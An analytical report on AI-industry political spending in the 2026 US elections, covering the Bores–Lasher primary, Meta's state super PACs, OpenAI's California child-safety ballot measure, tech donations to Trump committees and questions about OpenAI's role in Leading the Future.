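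The groups supporting Bores tried to shift attention to his attackers. Dream NYC ran an ad exposing Think Big's donors, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). In an essay in The Nation a week before the vote, Bores (2026) presented the race as a test of whether the public would get a say in AI or whether politicians who tried to regulate it would face "political destruction". He answered the charge about Anthropic by describing the race as "one ideology versus another" and saying his side included teachers and activists as well as technology workers.

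Both sides also faced accusations of covert campaigning online. According to The Verge Today, Politico found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favour of Bores, and evidence connecting them to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* accused Leading the Future of sponsoring influencers without disclosure and of impersonating Bores's supporters. This accusation deserves some caution because it came from a committed supporter.

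### Lasher, the other candidates and the vote

Micah Lasher, a 44-year-old assembly member from the Upper West Side, was the establishment candidate. He pitched himself as the most experienced person in the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Nadler had chosen him as his successor. Lasher had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director and had also worked for former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and both endorsed him. Bloomberg also put $10 million into Stand for New York, a super PAC supporting Lasher. Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed candidates in the city's other competitive House primaries but not in this one.

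Nuestro PAC, a group that supposedly promotes Latino interests, spent more than $3 million against Lasher, although no leading candidate was Latino. City & State suspected a link to the AI fight because one of Nuestro's main funders had received a large gift from a fund of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The connection is thin, and the totals for Bores above do not include Nuestro's money.

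According to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*, Schlossberg wanted to make the Democratic Party cool again, and George Conway, a lawyer known for attacking Trump, campaigned on impeachment. Nina Schwalbe, a public health expert, became better known only towards the end of the race.

Early polls were nearly useless. In March each network gave Transformer a poll, and the two barely resembled each other, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported:

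| Candidate | Public First's poll, March (%) | Leading the Future's poll, March (%) | Result, 23 June (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 19 | 6 | 39 |
| Bores | 20 | 11 | 35 |
| Schlossberg | 18 | 23 | 11 |
| Conway | 13 | 13 | 6 |

A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11%. Lasher was already the clear favourite on prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. By late May an Emerson poll showed the race level, according to The Verge Today, and at one point the markets gave Bores a 41% chance.

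Lasher won by about four points and Schwalbe got 7%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). These results are based on 98% of voting machines.

In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Rogelberg reported that he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

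### Did the attack ads defeat Bores?

City & State's account of election night listed OpenAI among the winners. The industry had spent $8 million opposing Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, and he lost. The race was close enough that the ads could have decided it. With 87% of ballots counted, Lasher led by 4,284 votes, according to The Forward's *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*. About 2,150 people, or 2% of those who voted, switching from Bores to Lasher would have produced that lead, and months of attack ads could plausibly change that many votes.

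Think Big's $8 million could have decided the race, but so could almost anything else in Lasher's favour, including Nadler's support, the governor's endorsement or Bloomberg's $10 million. After subtracting the spending against each candidate, Bores had at least $10 million in outside support and Lasher had about $7 million. If Think Big's spending defeated Bores, there must be some reason why more than twice as much money spent in his favour failed to save him. One possible reason is that the attacks had months to influence voters, while most of the support arrived in the last two weeks.

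Calvin believes the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that "the backlash from their push" lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Michigan Public also reported shortly before the vote that the ads seemed to have mainly raised his profile. This is plausible for a little-known legislator, but his rise in the polls is weak evidence for it. Lasher, whom no AI network attacked, rose by 20 points from Public First's March poll, compared with 15 for Bores, and by 33 points from Leading the Future's poll, compared with 24 for Bores. Undecided voters in a crowded primary usually settle on the leading candidates near the end, so Bores would probably have gained many of his points without the attacks.

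Leading the Future's own behaviour suggests that its leaders did not think the attack had worked. When Axios asked Vlasto about the result, he said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The network also did not try a similar attack before November on Scott Wiener or Manny Rutinel, the sponsors of AI laws in California and Colorado.

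A pollster could settle much of this by showing Think Big's ads to a random group of likely voters, showing something unrelated to another group, and comparing the two groups' support for Bores. Campaigns often test ads this way before paying to run them, so Leading the Future may already have such results. But a test of single ads would miss any backlash caused by news coverage of the spending. Regular polls before and after each burst of ads would help detect that backlash, if one pollster had asked the same questions throughout.

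### Was the money wasted?

AI companies and allied groups spent about $27 million to influence a choice between two supporters of the RAISE Act, one of whom won. Kovacevich thought neither side got what it wanted, because Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat and Public First had not elected a champion it could boast about.

Brad Carson of Public First Action seemed to accept half of this before the vote. He told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way". If that was true, the network's $13 million bought very little for AI policy in this seat. The same sum would have paid for eight campaigns the size of the network's next largest, which supported Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Together, all the groups supporting Bores spent around $500 per vote he received.

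Carson could reply that Bores and Lasher were not interchangeable. Cosponsoring a colleague's bill takes much less commitment than writing it and defending it against the industry, and few members of Congress know enough about AI to draft a law themselves. Lasher's first term will provide some evidence of how much Public First lost when Bores was defeated. The loss was small if Lasher introduces frontier safety bills and fights preemption when his party's leaders want a compromise, and larger if he only votes the way Public First wants.

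The spending is easier to defend for its effect on other legislators than for its effect on this seat. Public First had promised that no politician who supported safeguards would stand alone, and this was the first serious test of that promise. If it had left Bores to face $8 million of attacks by himself, other legislators would have concluded that the promise was worthless. Instead, a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could conclude that the industry may spend millions against her, but that somebody else may spend even more to defend her. Bores warned that the attacks would deter others. If he was right, the number of state legislators willing to sponsor strict AI bills should fall in 2027, especially among those planning to run for Congress. Interviews with legislators who decided against sponsoring such a bill would be better evidence than a count of sponsors, since a bill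 can also fail to attract sponsors because it is badly written.

### Did the race make AI an election issue?

New York magazine put Bores on its cover. A week after he lost, Carson claimed that the political risk now lay in "ignoring the public demand for safeguards", Axios reported. Sledge suggested in October that the story of AI in the midterms might turn out to be this one primary, which had pushed the industry out of public view. On that view, Leading the Future won the race but damaged its own cause by making AI money a target for candidates.

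It is less clear that the race made voters care more about AI. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had grown in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39, according to Rogelberg. Even in Manhattan, Think Big apparently thought ICE was a better subject for its ads than AI. Data centres and jobs were also in the news across the country in 2026, which gave people other reasons to think about AI. To isolate the effect of the race, a pollster would have to compare the rise in AI's importance among Democrats around New York, who saw these ads for months, with the rise among similar voters in a city such as Boston. If the rise was about the same in both places, the money mostly got the attention of people who already followed politics as part of their job.

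## State elections: Meta's super PACs and OpenAI's California ballot measure

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, so most of the AI rules that bind companies come from the states. States have led on AI regulation for three years while President Trump has pressed for a federal framework, according to Jenkins in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). In California alone, legislators were considering more than 50 bills to regulate AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Democrats hold a supermajority there, so moderate Democrats often decide whether a bill passes. One friendly legislator's vote also carries more weight than in Washington, because the California Assembly has 80 members and the US House has 435.

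State legislative races are also usually cheap. A Meta-funded committee spent less than $40,000 on each of the Texas House members it supported, which would buy very little in a race for Congress. Many voters in legislative primaries know nothing about the candidates, and a few mailers may be their only source of information.

Outside spending on California's legislative races had passed $128 million by 29 October 2026, compared with $74.2 million in 2022, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). An individual may give a legislative candidate only $5,900 per election, but independent expenditures have no limit. The federal trackers miss almost all state-level spending of this kind.

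### Meta's committees

Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told NPR that technology money in earlier elections came mainly from executives' own donations and from corporate PACs (*AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, WYSU, 2026). Meta instead paid from its company treasury. Leading the Future's large donors are individuals, and Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the $40 million it gave in elections. Meta, joined by Google in California, is therefore the clearest case of a frontier AI developer using corporate money to elect candidates.

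Meta put $65 million into two super PACs launched in the autumn of 2025, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). The American Technology Excellence Project, which works in several states, got $45 million, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California got $20 million. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, run the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Barchart. Two smaller committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, paid for ads and mail. Meta also helped fund California Leads, a separate group.

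| Committee | From Meta ($ million) | Known spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | 45 | About 6, in gifts to other political groups |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | 20 | 0.6, for a housing bond |
| Forge the Future (Texas) | 1.4 | 1.2, on Republican primaries |
| Making Our Tomorrow (Illinois) | – | About 0.75, on four primaries |
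| California Leads | Shared with Google and others | 17, on legislative races |

Adding these rows together may count some money twice. For example, some of Meta's contribution to California Leads may have come out of the $20 million, and the $45 million may have paid for the smaller committees. The Houston Chronicle described Forge the Future as backed by that $45 million, in a story reposted by The Weaker Party as *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026).

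In June 2026 the anonymous tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* called the two large committees dormant and counted only $1.9 million of spending by Meta, all of it in Texas and Illinois. "Dormant" was probably too strong, because ProPublica, which collects the reports that political organisations file with the tax authorities, lists about $6 million in gifts from the American Technology Excellence Project. However, any gift to another of Meta's committees would be a transfer rather than additional spending. Either way, the $65 million is a poor measure of Meta's spending on races.

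### Texas and Illinois

Forge the Future received $1.365 million from Meta in February 2026 and spent most of it before the Republican primaries in March. Waltens, an editor at the conservative news site Texas Scorecard, took these amounts from the committee's state filings:

| Candidate | Office | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | $194,000 |
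| David Cook | State Senate | $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | $152,000 |
| Eight incumbents | State House | About $215,000 in total |

The comptroller, who got the most, is the state's chief tax collector and has no vote on AI bills, but the office certifies data centres for a sales tax exemption. Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to restrict such projects because of the state's water shortage. The Texas Tribune (2026) expected the issue to dominate the legislature's 2027 session. Meta's interest in data centres is a much likelier reason for the spending than fear of a frontier safety law. The payments to House incumbents, about $27,000 each, look more like a way to earn goodwill before that session than an attempt to change who held the seats.

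Making Our Tomorrow supported four candidates for the Illinois legislature in the March primaries, and only Paul Kendrick, who was running for a Chicago seat, won. Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and the incumbent Jamie Andrade lost, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

The choice of candidates is a simpler explanation for the losses than resentment of Meta's money, though voters may have resented it. A sports betting committee, whose interests differed from Meta's, spent more than $2.5 million on ten Illinois legislative races and won seven. The three candidates it lost with, Andrade, Kearney and Braun, also had Meta's support. Meta's committee also spent late. Going by the tracker's entries, well over a third of its money went out in the last two weeks.

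### California

Meta and Google provided most of the money for California Leads, which spent $17 million on legislative races. Grow California, funded mainly by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent another $24 million. The two committees accounted for 30% of all independent expenditures in those races, according to Wolffe's (2026) *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*. Both mostly supported moderate Democrats against more progressive, union-backed ones, and at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats. A Meta-funded committee supported Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city council member who won an Assembly seat (Wolffe, 2026, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*).

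In Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties, interest groups spent $9.2 million before the June primary attacking Ada Briceño and promoting Mark Pulido. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two local card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño, a labour leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April, before this spending, she had a clear lead over Pulido, the closest Democrat, in her campaign's own polling. Pulido finished in the top two, who advance to the November ballot in California whatever their party, and went on to win the seat.

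That was more than Think Big spent against Alex Bores, even though this race was for a seat in a state legislature. Briceño says the money "absolutely" explains the result. As the losing candidate, she has a reason to blame it, and a campaign's own poll is not strong evidence of a lead. But the claim is more convincing here than in most races that AI money touched. The outside groups outspent her outside supporters by about 18 to 1, whereas Bores had more outside money on his side than against him. The groups also started nearly eight weeks before the vote, and few people know much about an Assembly candidate beforehand.

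Jackie Elward, a progressive city council member north of San Francisco, survived a similar campaign. A super PAC backed by two Silicon Valley billionaires (probably Grow California) spent nearly $4 million supporting her Democratic opponent, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). But labour unions supported her, and the state regulator's list of top contributors shows $1.6 million given to committees formed to elect her. She also made the billionaires' money a theme of her campaign. Two races are limited evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that a large advertising advantage works best against a candidate who cannot respond to it.

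Political analysts told KQED that the technology groups had mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts, so the money mattered only where it helped one Democrat beat another.

The industry did worse in the California governor's race, the contest that voters followed most closely. Committees supporting San José mayor Matt Mahan raised more than $25 million, including gifts from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mahan did not make the November ballot. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race*, Meta had given $245,000 to a committee supporting Becerra, who did make the ballot.

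### What Meta wants from the states

Meta also objects to a patchwork of state AI laws. When it announced the American Technology Excellence Project, the company complained of more than 1,100 AI-related bills in the states in 2025 and said restrictive laws could hold back innovation, according to CIO Dive. It also said the "regulatory environment could stifle innovation" in California, its home state, according to CDO Magazine's *Meta to Launch California Super PAC Backing AI-Friendly Candidates* (2025).

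The figure of 1,100 is a poor measure of frontier safety legislation, because Barchart describes the same 1,100 as technology bills in general. Very few states have passed a law that requires safety plans for the most capable models, and such a law would affect Meta much less than rules about what its products may show to teenagers or where it may build data centres.

Child safety is a large part of this. The American Technology Excellence Project has three stated priorities: defending American technology companies, promoting AI, and giving parents control over what their children do online and with AI. A law built around parental control leaves much of the work to parents, though they may well want that control, whereas a law that restricts the product leaves the work to Meta. The company has good reason to care which kind of law states pass. In August 2026 it agreed to pay Texas $1 billion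 in a child safety case, to verify ages more strictly and to limit teenagers to two hours a day (Klibanoff, 2026, *Meta to pay Texas $1 billion in child safety case*). The payment was about fifteen times what Meta had put into its two main super PACs.

Johnson and Kimelman report that critics see the spending as an attempt to buy the legislature, while the industry says it is speaking up for itself like any other interest group. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Fortune that a California governor "weak on tech accountability" could save Mahan's donors money in other states as well. This is plausible, since a large state's rules can in practice apply nationwide.

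The industry's reply would be more persuasive if its opponents could spend as much. Unions can in some districts, and regularly do. Nobody with comparable money campaigns for frontier safety laws in state legislative primaries, although Public First does so in races for Congress. But the California donors include Airbnb, Uber and crypto investors, who care about rentals, drivers and taxes. A moderate they helped elect may be friendlier to business in general and still vote for a frontier safety bill.

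### OpenAI's child safety measure

OpenAI tried to influence California law through a ballot measure. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep children away from chatbots that might encourage self-harm, violence or eating disorders. He said the state could not prepare young people for AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether". In October, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, filed a ballot initiative modeled on the vetoed bill. OpenAI filed a narrower one in December, according to a news story reposted by MEXC. The company had built a team to work on California ballot measures that summer because it expected opposition to its corporate restructuring.

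This was a new route for AI policy. California's earlier bills on frontier AI had all started in the legislature, and one grew out of a report by independent experts (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company that sponsors an initiative writes the text itself, as Uber and its allies did with Proposition 22.

Under both initiatives, whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI's mostly repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems, according to CalMatters (2026). OpenAI's initiative could still have been useful to the company, because a voter who wanted to protect children might have voted for both, and if OpenAI's had got more votes, it would have cancelled the stricter one.

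On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, stopped chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children, and banned advertising aimed at children, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* adds that companies would have needed a parent's consent to sell a child's data, and that independent auditors would have reported safety risks to the state attorney general. These terms went well beyond OpenAI's first proposal, but Common Sense Media also gave up some of its own terms. OpenAI was to commit at least $10 million, according to two unnamed people cited in The Gentle Light's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Reach Compromise on California Child-Safety Ballot Measure*, though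 this figure does not come from a state filing.

Other child safety groups objected. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California said the measure would shield companies from accountability, LAist reported in *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. A coalition argued in a letter, described in another story reposted by MEXC, that the measure defined harm too narrowly, weakened enforcement and made it harder for families to sue. These complaints were more serious because the measure would have been hard to change. CalMatters reported that it would amend the state constitution, and Ballotpedia that it would change ordinary state law. Legislators cannot freely rewrite either kind of measure once voters have approved it, so a weak definition of harm could have lasted for years while chatbots changed every few months.

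The groups also disagreed about whose measure it was. Common Sense Media said it had written the text. Adam Billen of Encode AI replied that "all of the legal authority" belonged to OpenAI, which could withdraw the initiative or pay to collect signatures. He complained that the company had not withdrawn it, and said that filing an initiative and funding a committee was a common tactic in California. The tactic gives a company leverage over legislators by threatening a public vote.

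Neither the measure nor the stricter initiative that Common Sense Media had filed in October reached the voters. The state regulator's November list of large contributors (FPPC, 2026) covers ballot measures on housing, taxes, voter identification and several other subjects, but none on chatbots, and a $10 million campaign would easily have qualified for the list. OpenAI thus avoided both a public vote on a ban it had opposed and the cost of a full campaign.

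The same list does show OpenAI giving $500,000 to the campaign for Proposition 1, a bond for veterans' and affordable housing. Anthropic also gave $500,000, Meta's California committee gave $602,000, and two regional carpenters' unions had each given $1 million. The bond was unrelated to AI, but supporting it gave all three companies a chance to build goodwill with state politicians.

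## Donations to President Trump's committees and allied groups

AI executives and companies also gave heavily to President Trump's committees and allied groups after he had won his second term, although he cannot run again. He can issue executive orders, approve contracts and fill White House posts without waiting for Congress, so companies with business before the government have reasons to please him that are unrelated to the next election.

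### The inaugural committee

An inaugural committee pays for the ceremonies and parties when a president takes office. Companies may give to it directly and without limit because it is not a campaign, and it names its donors only months later. Trump's second inauguration raised $239 million, more than twice the record set by his first, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. Technology companies and executives, excluding the crypto industry, gave $35 million of that.

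Google, Amazon, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia each gave $1 million, and Microsoft gave $750,000, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money. Anthropic is not among the million-dollar donors that Public Citizen names. A $1 million gift came with an invitation to a "candlelight dinner" with Trump and Vice President JD Vance, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Trump's Corrupt Transactions* (2026).

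A $1 million donation gives a company little advantage over its rivals when nearly all of them donate the same amount. The companies probably worried more about being the only one that had not donated, especially since Trump said that technology executives had all "hated me in my first term".

The donors gave more public-spirited reasons. Altman, who had once given six-figure sums to help elect Joe Biden and Senate Democrats, said Trump would "lead our country into the age of A.I." and that he wanted to help America stay ahead. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said Trump seemed to have a lot of energy for reducing regulation and that "if I can help him do that, I'm going to help him". Trump said of the billionaires at his inauguration that "they're not going to get anything from me".

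### MAGA Inc. and the Brockmans' $25 million

MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, raised 96% of its money from donors of $1 million or more, according to the Brennan Center, and had $294 million in the bank around the end of 2025. A week before the inauguration, it received $5 million from Tools for Humanity, the company behind the cryptocurrency Worldcoin. Altman co-founded the start-up, which has never disclosed another federal contribution. It may have been as interested in crypto policy as in AI.

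In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna made a much larger gift of $25 million to MAGA Inc., though some reports credit the whole sum to him. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that the super PAC raised $102 million in the second half of the year, so the gift was nearly a quarter of the total. Until that month, Brockman's largest federal contribution had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

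The couple gave Leading the Future the same amount that month. That network chooses candidates for their views on AI, whereas MAGA Inc. said it would help those who support Trump's agenda, beginning with border security and safe streets, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk intends to bankroll GOP campaigns ahead of midterm elections*. A donor who only wanted friendlier votes on AI in Congress would have little reason to choose MAGA Inc., so the gift makes more sense as support for Trump himself or as a way to earn his goodwill.

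Brockman's explanation is consistent with either interpretation. He wrote in a public statement quoted by The Independent that the couple's contributions reflected support for "policies that advance American innovation" and for constructive dialogue between the government and the technology sector.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the other main funders of Leading the Future, gave MAGA Inc. $6 million in early 2025 and another $6 million in March 2026. In the 2024 election, Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting Trump and later the same amount to one supporting Kamala Harris.

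### Elon Musk

Musk owns xAI, a frontier AI developer that is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. He spent about $290 million to support Trump and other Republicans in 2024, far more than all the AI committees spent on races in 2026. Most of the money went through his super PAC, America PAC.

America PAC concentrated on getting voters to the polls and could work closely with Trump's campaign to do so. The ban on coordination applies mainly to advertising, and a 2024 FEC ruling had let campaigns work with outside groups on door-to-door canvassing. James Blair, the campaign's political director, told Fortune (2024) that the ruling let the campaign "gain more benefit" from such groups. The campaign could then spend its own money, which comes from capped donations, on other things.

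Musk then ran the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project, and said he would do "a lot less" political spending. He fell out with Trump in 2025 and promised to start his own party. Yet on 27 June 2025 he gave $5 million each to MAGA Inc. and the two main super PACs for congressional Republicans, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reported that he had given at least $90 million towards the midterms by the end of June 2026, more than any other individual.

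In July Musk revived America PAC to raise turnout among conservatives who often skip midterms, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026). By 3 September the PAC had reported spending $800,476 on congressional races, including about $123,000 for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, which was the largest item, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

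Turnout work helps every Republican on the ballot, whatever they think about AI. Musk also has large interests in rockets, satellites and cars, so the totals that include all his spending as AI money make the industry's political effort look much bigger than it was.

### Innovation Council Action

In October 2025 NBC News reported that the White House was unhappy with AI donors for funding Leading the Future, which also supported Democrats. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reported that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit launched on 29 March 2026, was meant to placate Trump's allies. The nonprofit promised to spend $100 million promoting the president's AI agenda in the midterms and planned to score members of Congress on their support for that agenda.

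Innovation Council's public leader was Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff who had founded MAGA Inc. He told Fox News that the group existed to make sure Trump "doesn't fight that battle alone". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had just stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser, endorsed it. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) later reported that company records listed three directors, two of whom were the president and chief operating officer of Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures. The third appeared to be a consultant who manages Vance's relationships with donors. Craft said that it was not a donor and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

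The group has disclosed no donors. The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) called the crypto investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss and people around xAI "reported donors", but it cited no filing or named source, so this is weak evidence that they donated.

The promised $100 million campaign did not appear. A related committee, Innovation Council PAC, closed on 30 April without raising or spending any money. The nonprofit had filed to dissolve the day before, then cancelled the filing 11 minutes later, according to Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*. A spokesperson said the $100 million plan had never been tied to that PAC. But in June a promotional video had 15 views, and Transformer found no election spending by the nonprofit, no gifts to federal committees and no advertising on Google or Meta.

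By November, Hashim still could not find any gifts to other PACs and wrote that the money "never materialized". The group had sponsored a policy event with Breitbart News in August and registered a lobbyist in late October. It may also have paid for advocacy that does not appear in election filings, since the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, collected evidence that paid influencers had spread some of the group's videos. Totals of AI election spending should not include the $100 million.

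### What donors wanted and what the administration did

The table lists the main donations, the donors' aims, and the administration's later actions. Most of the information comes from Campaign Legal Center, Public Citizen and Massoglia.

| Donor | Gift | What the donor wanted | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | $1 million, inauguration | Support for American AI | Repealed Biden's AI order, 20 January 2025; promoted OpenAI's Stargate data centres, 21 January |
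| Amazon | $1 million, plus nearly $0.9 million in services, inauguration | Less regulation | Published a deregulatory AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Google | $1 million, inauguration | Freedom to train AI on copyrighted work | Published the same plan; put co-founder Sergey Brin on the president's science and technology council, March 2026 |
| Meta | $1 million, inauguration | A better relationship with Trump | Put Mark Zuckerberg on the council, March 2026 |
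| Andreessen and Horowitz | $12 million, MAGA Inc., 2025 and 2026 | Light rules for AI and crypto | Dropped a case against Coinbase, in which their firm had invested, February 2025; put Andreessen on the council, March 2026 |
| The Brockmans | $25 million, MAGA Inc., September 2025 | "Policies that advance American innovation" | Ordered action against state AI laws, December 2025 |
| Elon Musk | About $290 million, 2024 election | Trump's victory | Gave him a government role, January 2025; told officials to contract with xAI |

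Most of these donors got something they wanted after giving, but this does not show that the donations were the reason. Trump had already promised in his 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order (Accountable.US, 2025), so he would very probably have repealed it without any inaugural donations.

The timing of the Brockmans' gift also does not show whether they gave to obtain a policy or because they already agreed with Trump. Trump signed the order against state AI laws three months after the gift, and the order was close to what Leading the Future wanted. But the budget bill he supported had included a moratorium on such laws well before September. The AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures that mostly favoured the industry, came out on 23 July, about seven weeks before the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future.

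The gift could still have made the issue a higher priority for the president, since he cannot act on everything he agrees with. Dated drafts of the order would help show whether it did. The gift did not prompt the order if officials had written most of it by August, but the case for influence would be much stronger if they began in October, after a meeting with Brockman.

Large donors also had some setbacks. Musk had spent more on Trump than anyone, yet Trump stood beside Altman on the first full day of his term to promote Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, xAI's main rival. In May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, a Musk ally, to run NASA, an agency very important to SpaceX. Despite Amazon's gifts, the White House called the company's reported plan to show customers the cost of tariffs "a hostile and political act", and Amazon dropped the plan. In September 2025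 the White House also withdrew its nomination of Brian Quintenz, who had worked at Andreessen Horowitz, to lead a financial regulator.

These cases rule out a fixed exchange of donations for favors, but donations may still have helped. Trump said he had withdrawn Isaacman's nomination because of Isaacman's past donations to Democrats. He nominated Isaacman again that November, after reconciling with Musk and in the same month that Isaacman gave MAGA Inc. $1 million.

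In early 2026, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon to replace Anthropic as a supplier. OpenAI's leaders had given more than $30 million to President Trump's committees and allied groups, while Anthropic had given his committees nothing on that scale. But Anthropic had also refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, regardless of donations.

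### The argument that the gifts bought access

Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's early spending on Trump brought clear "returns" in the form of policy influence. Donors can gain such influence without a secret bargain, by using a dinner, a phone call or a government post to make their case. People who cannot afford to give never get the same hearing. Saurav Ghosh, who works on campaign finance at the group, told The Intercept (2025) that inaugural funds suit this purpose because they are "very loosely regulated".

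The best-documented example in the group's tracker involves the tobacco industry. A subsidiary of Reynolds American gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on 30 April 2026. Two days later, industry executives complained to Trump about the regulation of e-cigarettes, and he reportedly called the head of the Food and Drug Administration immediately. Less than a week after that, the agency allowed flavoured products. Each step is known, including what the donors asked for, but nobody has published a comparable sequence of events for the Brockmans. The tracker, last updated in August 2026, has no entry for their gift.

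David Sacks is the strongest example of a Trump fundraiser who later influenced AI policy. He hosted a fundraiser in June 2024 that reportedly raised more than $12 million for Trump, and he and his wife gave $800,000. Trump made him his AI and crypto adviser that December. By May 2026, Sacks had left that job but was co-chairing the president's science and technology council. That month, he objected to a planned order under which developers would voluntarily give the government 90 days to review new models. Trump delayed the order, and on 2 June signed a version that Sacks had approved, which shortened the review to 30 days.

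On the day of the signing, a committee funded almost entirely by Sacks and his wife gave MAGA Inc. another $1 million, too late to explain the change. Sacks's years of access are a much better explanation, and his fundraising probably helped him get that access. But he also knew the industry well and had long opposed AI regulation, so a president who wanted light rules might have chosen him anyway.

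Campaign Legal Center wants limits on inaugural gifts and immediate disclosure of who gave them. These reforms would not have stopped the Brockmans from giving $25 million to MAGA Inc., because Citizens United and SpeechNow protect unlimited gifts to super PACs. The center also wants to overturn that legal framework.

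## OpenAI, its president's donations and the objections of its staff

Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million of their own money to the super PAC Leading the Future. Campaign finance law treats the gift as theirs alone, and so does OpenAI. Many people in Washington disagree, as did some of the company's staff, because Greg Brockman is its president and the super PAC campaigns over how strictly government should regulate OpenAI's products. If the gift was purely personal, it is not evidence of what OpenAI wants, but if it wasn't, OpenAI may be benefiting from a super PAC without being accountable for it.

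### What OpenAI denied

OpenAI gave its fullest answer in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, posted on 1 June 2026. The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It said staff could donate to political organisations or advise them, but spoke only for themselves when they did, and that no outside political group represented the company's views.

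Federal filings show no donations from OpenAI, which matches its claim about money. The rule was easy to keep, though, because the ban on gifts by federal contractors has probably applied to OpenAI since its deal with the Pentagon in early 2026. That ban does not cover gifts to nonprofits such as Build American AI, which the June statement did not mention. But Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reported that a spokesperson had told WIRED in May that OpenAI had given no funding or other support to either group.

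The Tech Oversight Project accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role, but nobody has shown that any sentence in OpenAI's statement was false. The better criticism is about what the statement left out.

### Chris Lehane's part in the founding

The statement did not mention Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whose department published it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane advised on creating Leading the Future, its two party-specific super PACs and Build American AI. The Wall Street Journal, which Obsolete quotes, reported that he and Brockman took part in early conversations with Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz about the need for industry-friendly policies.

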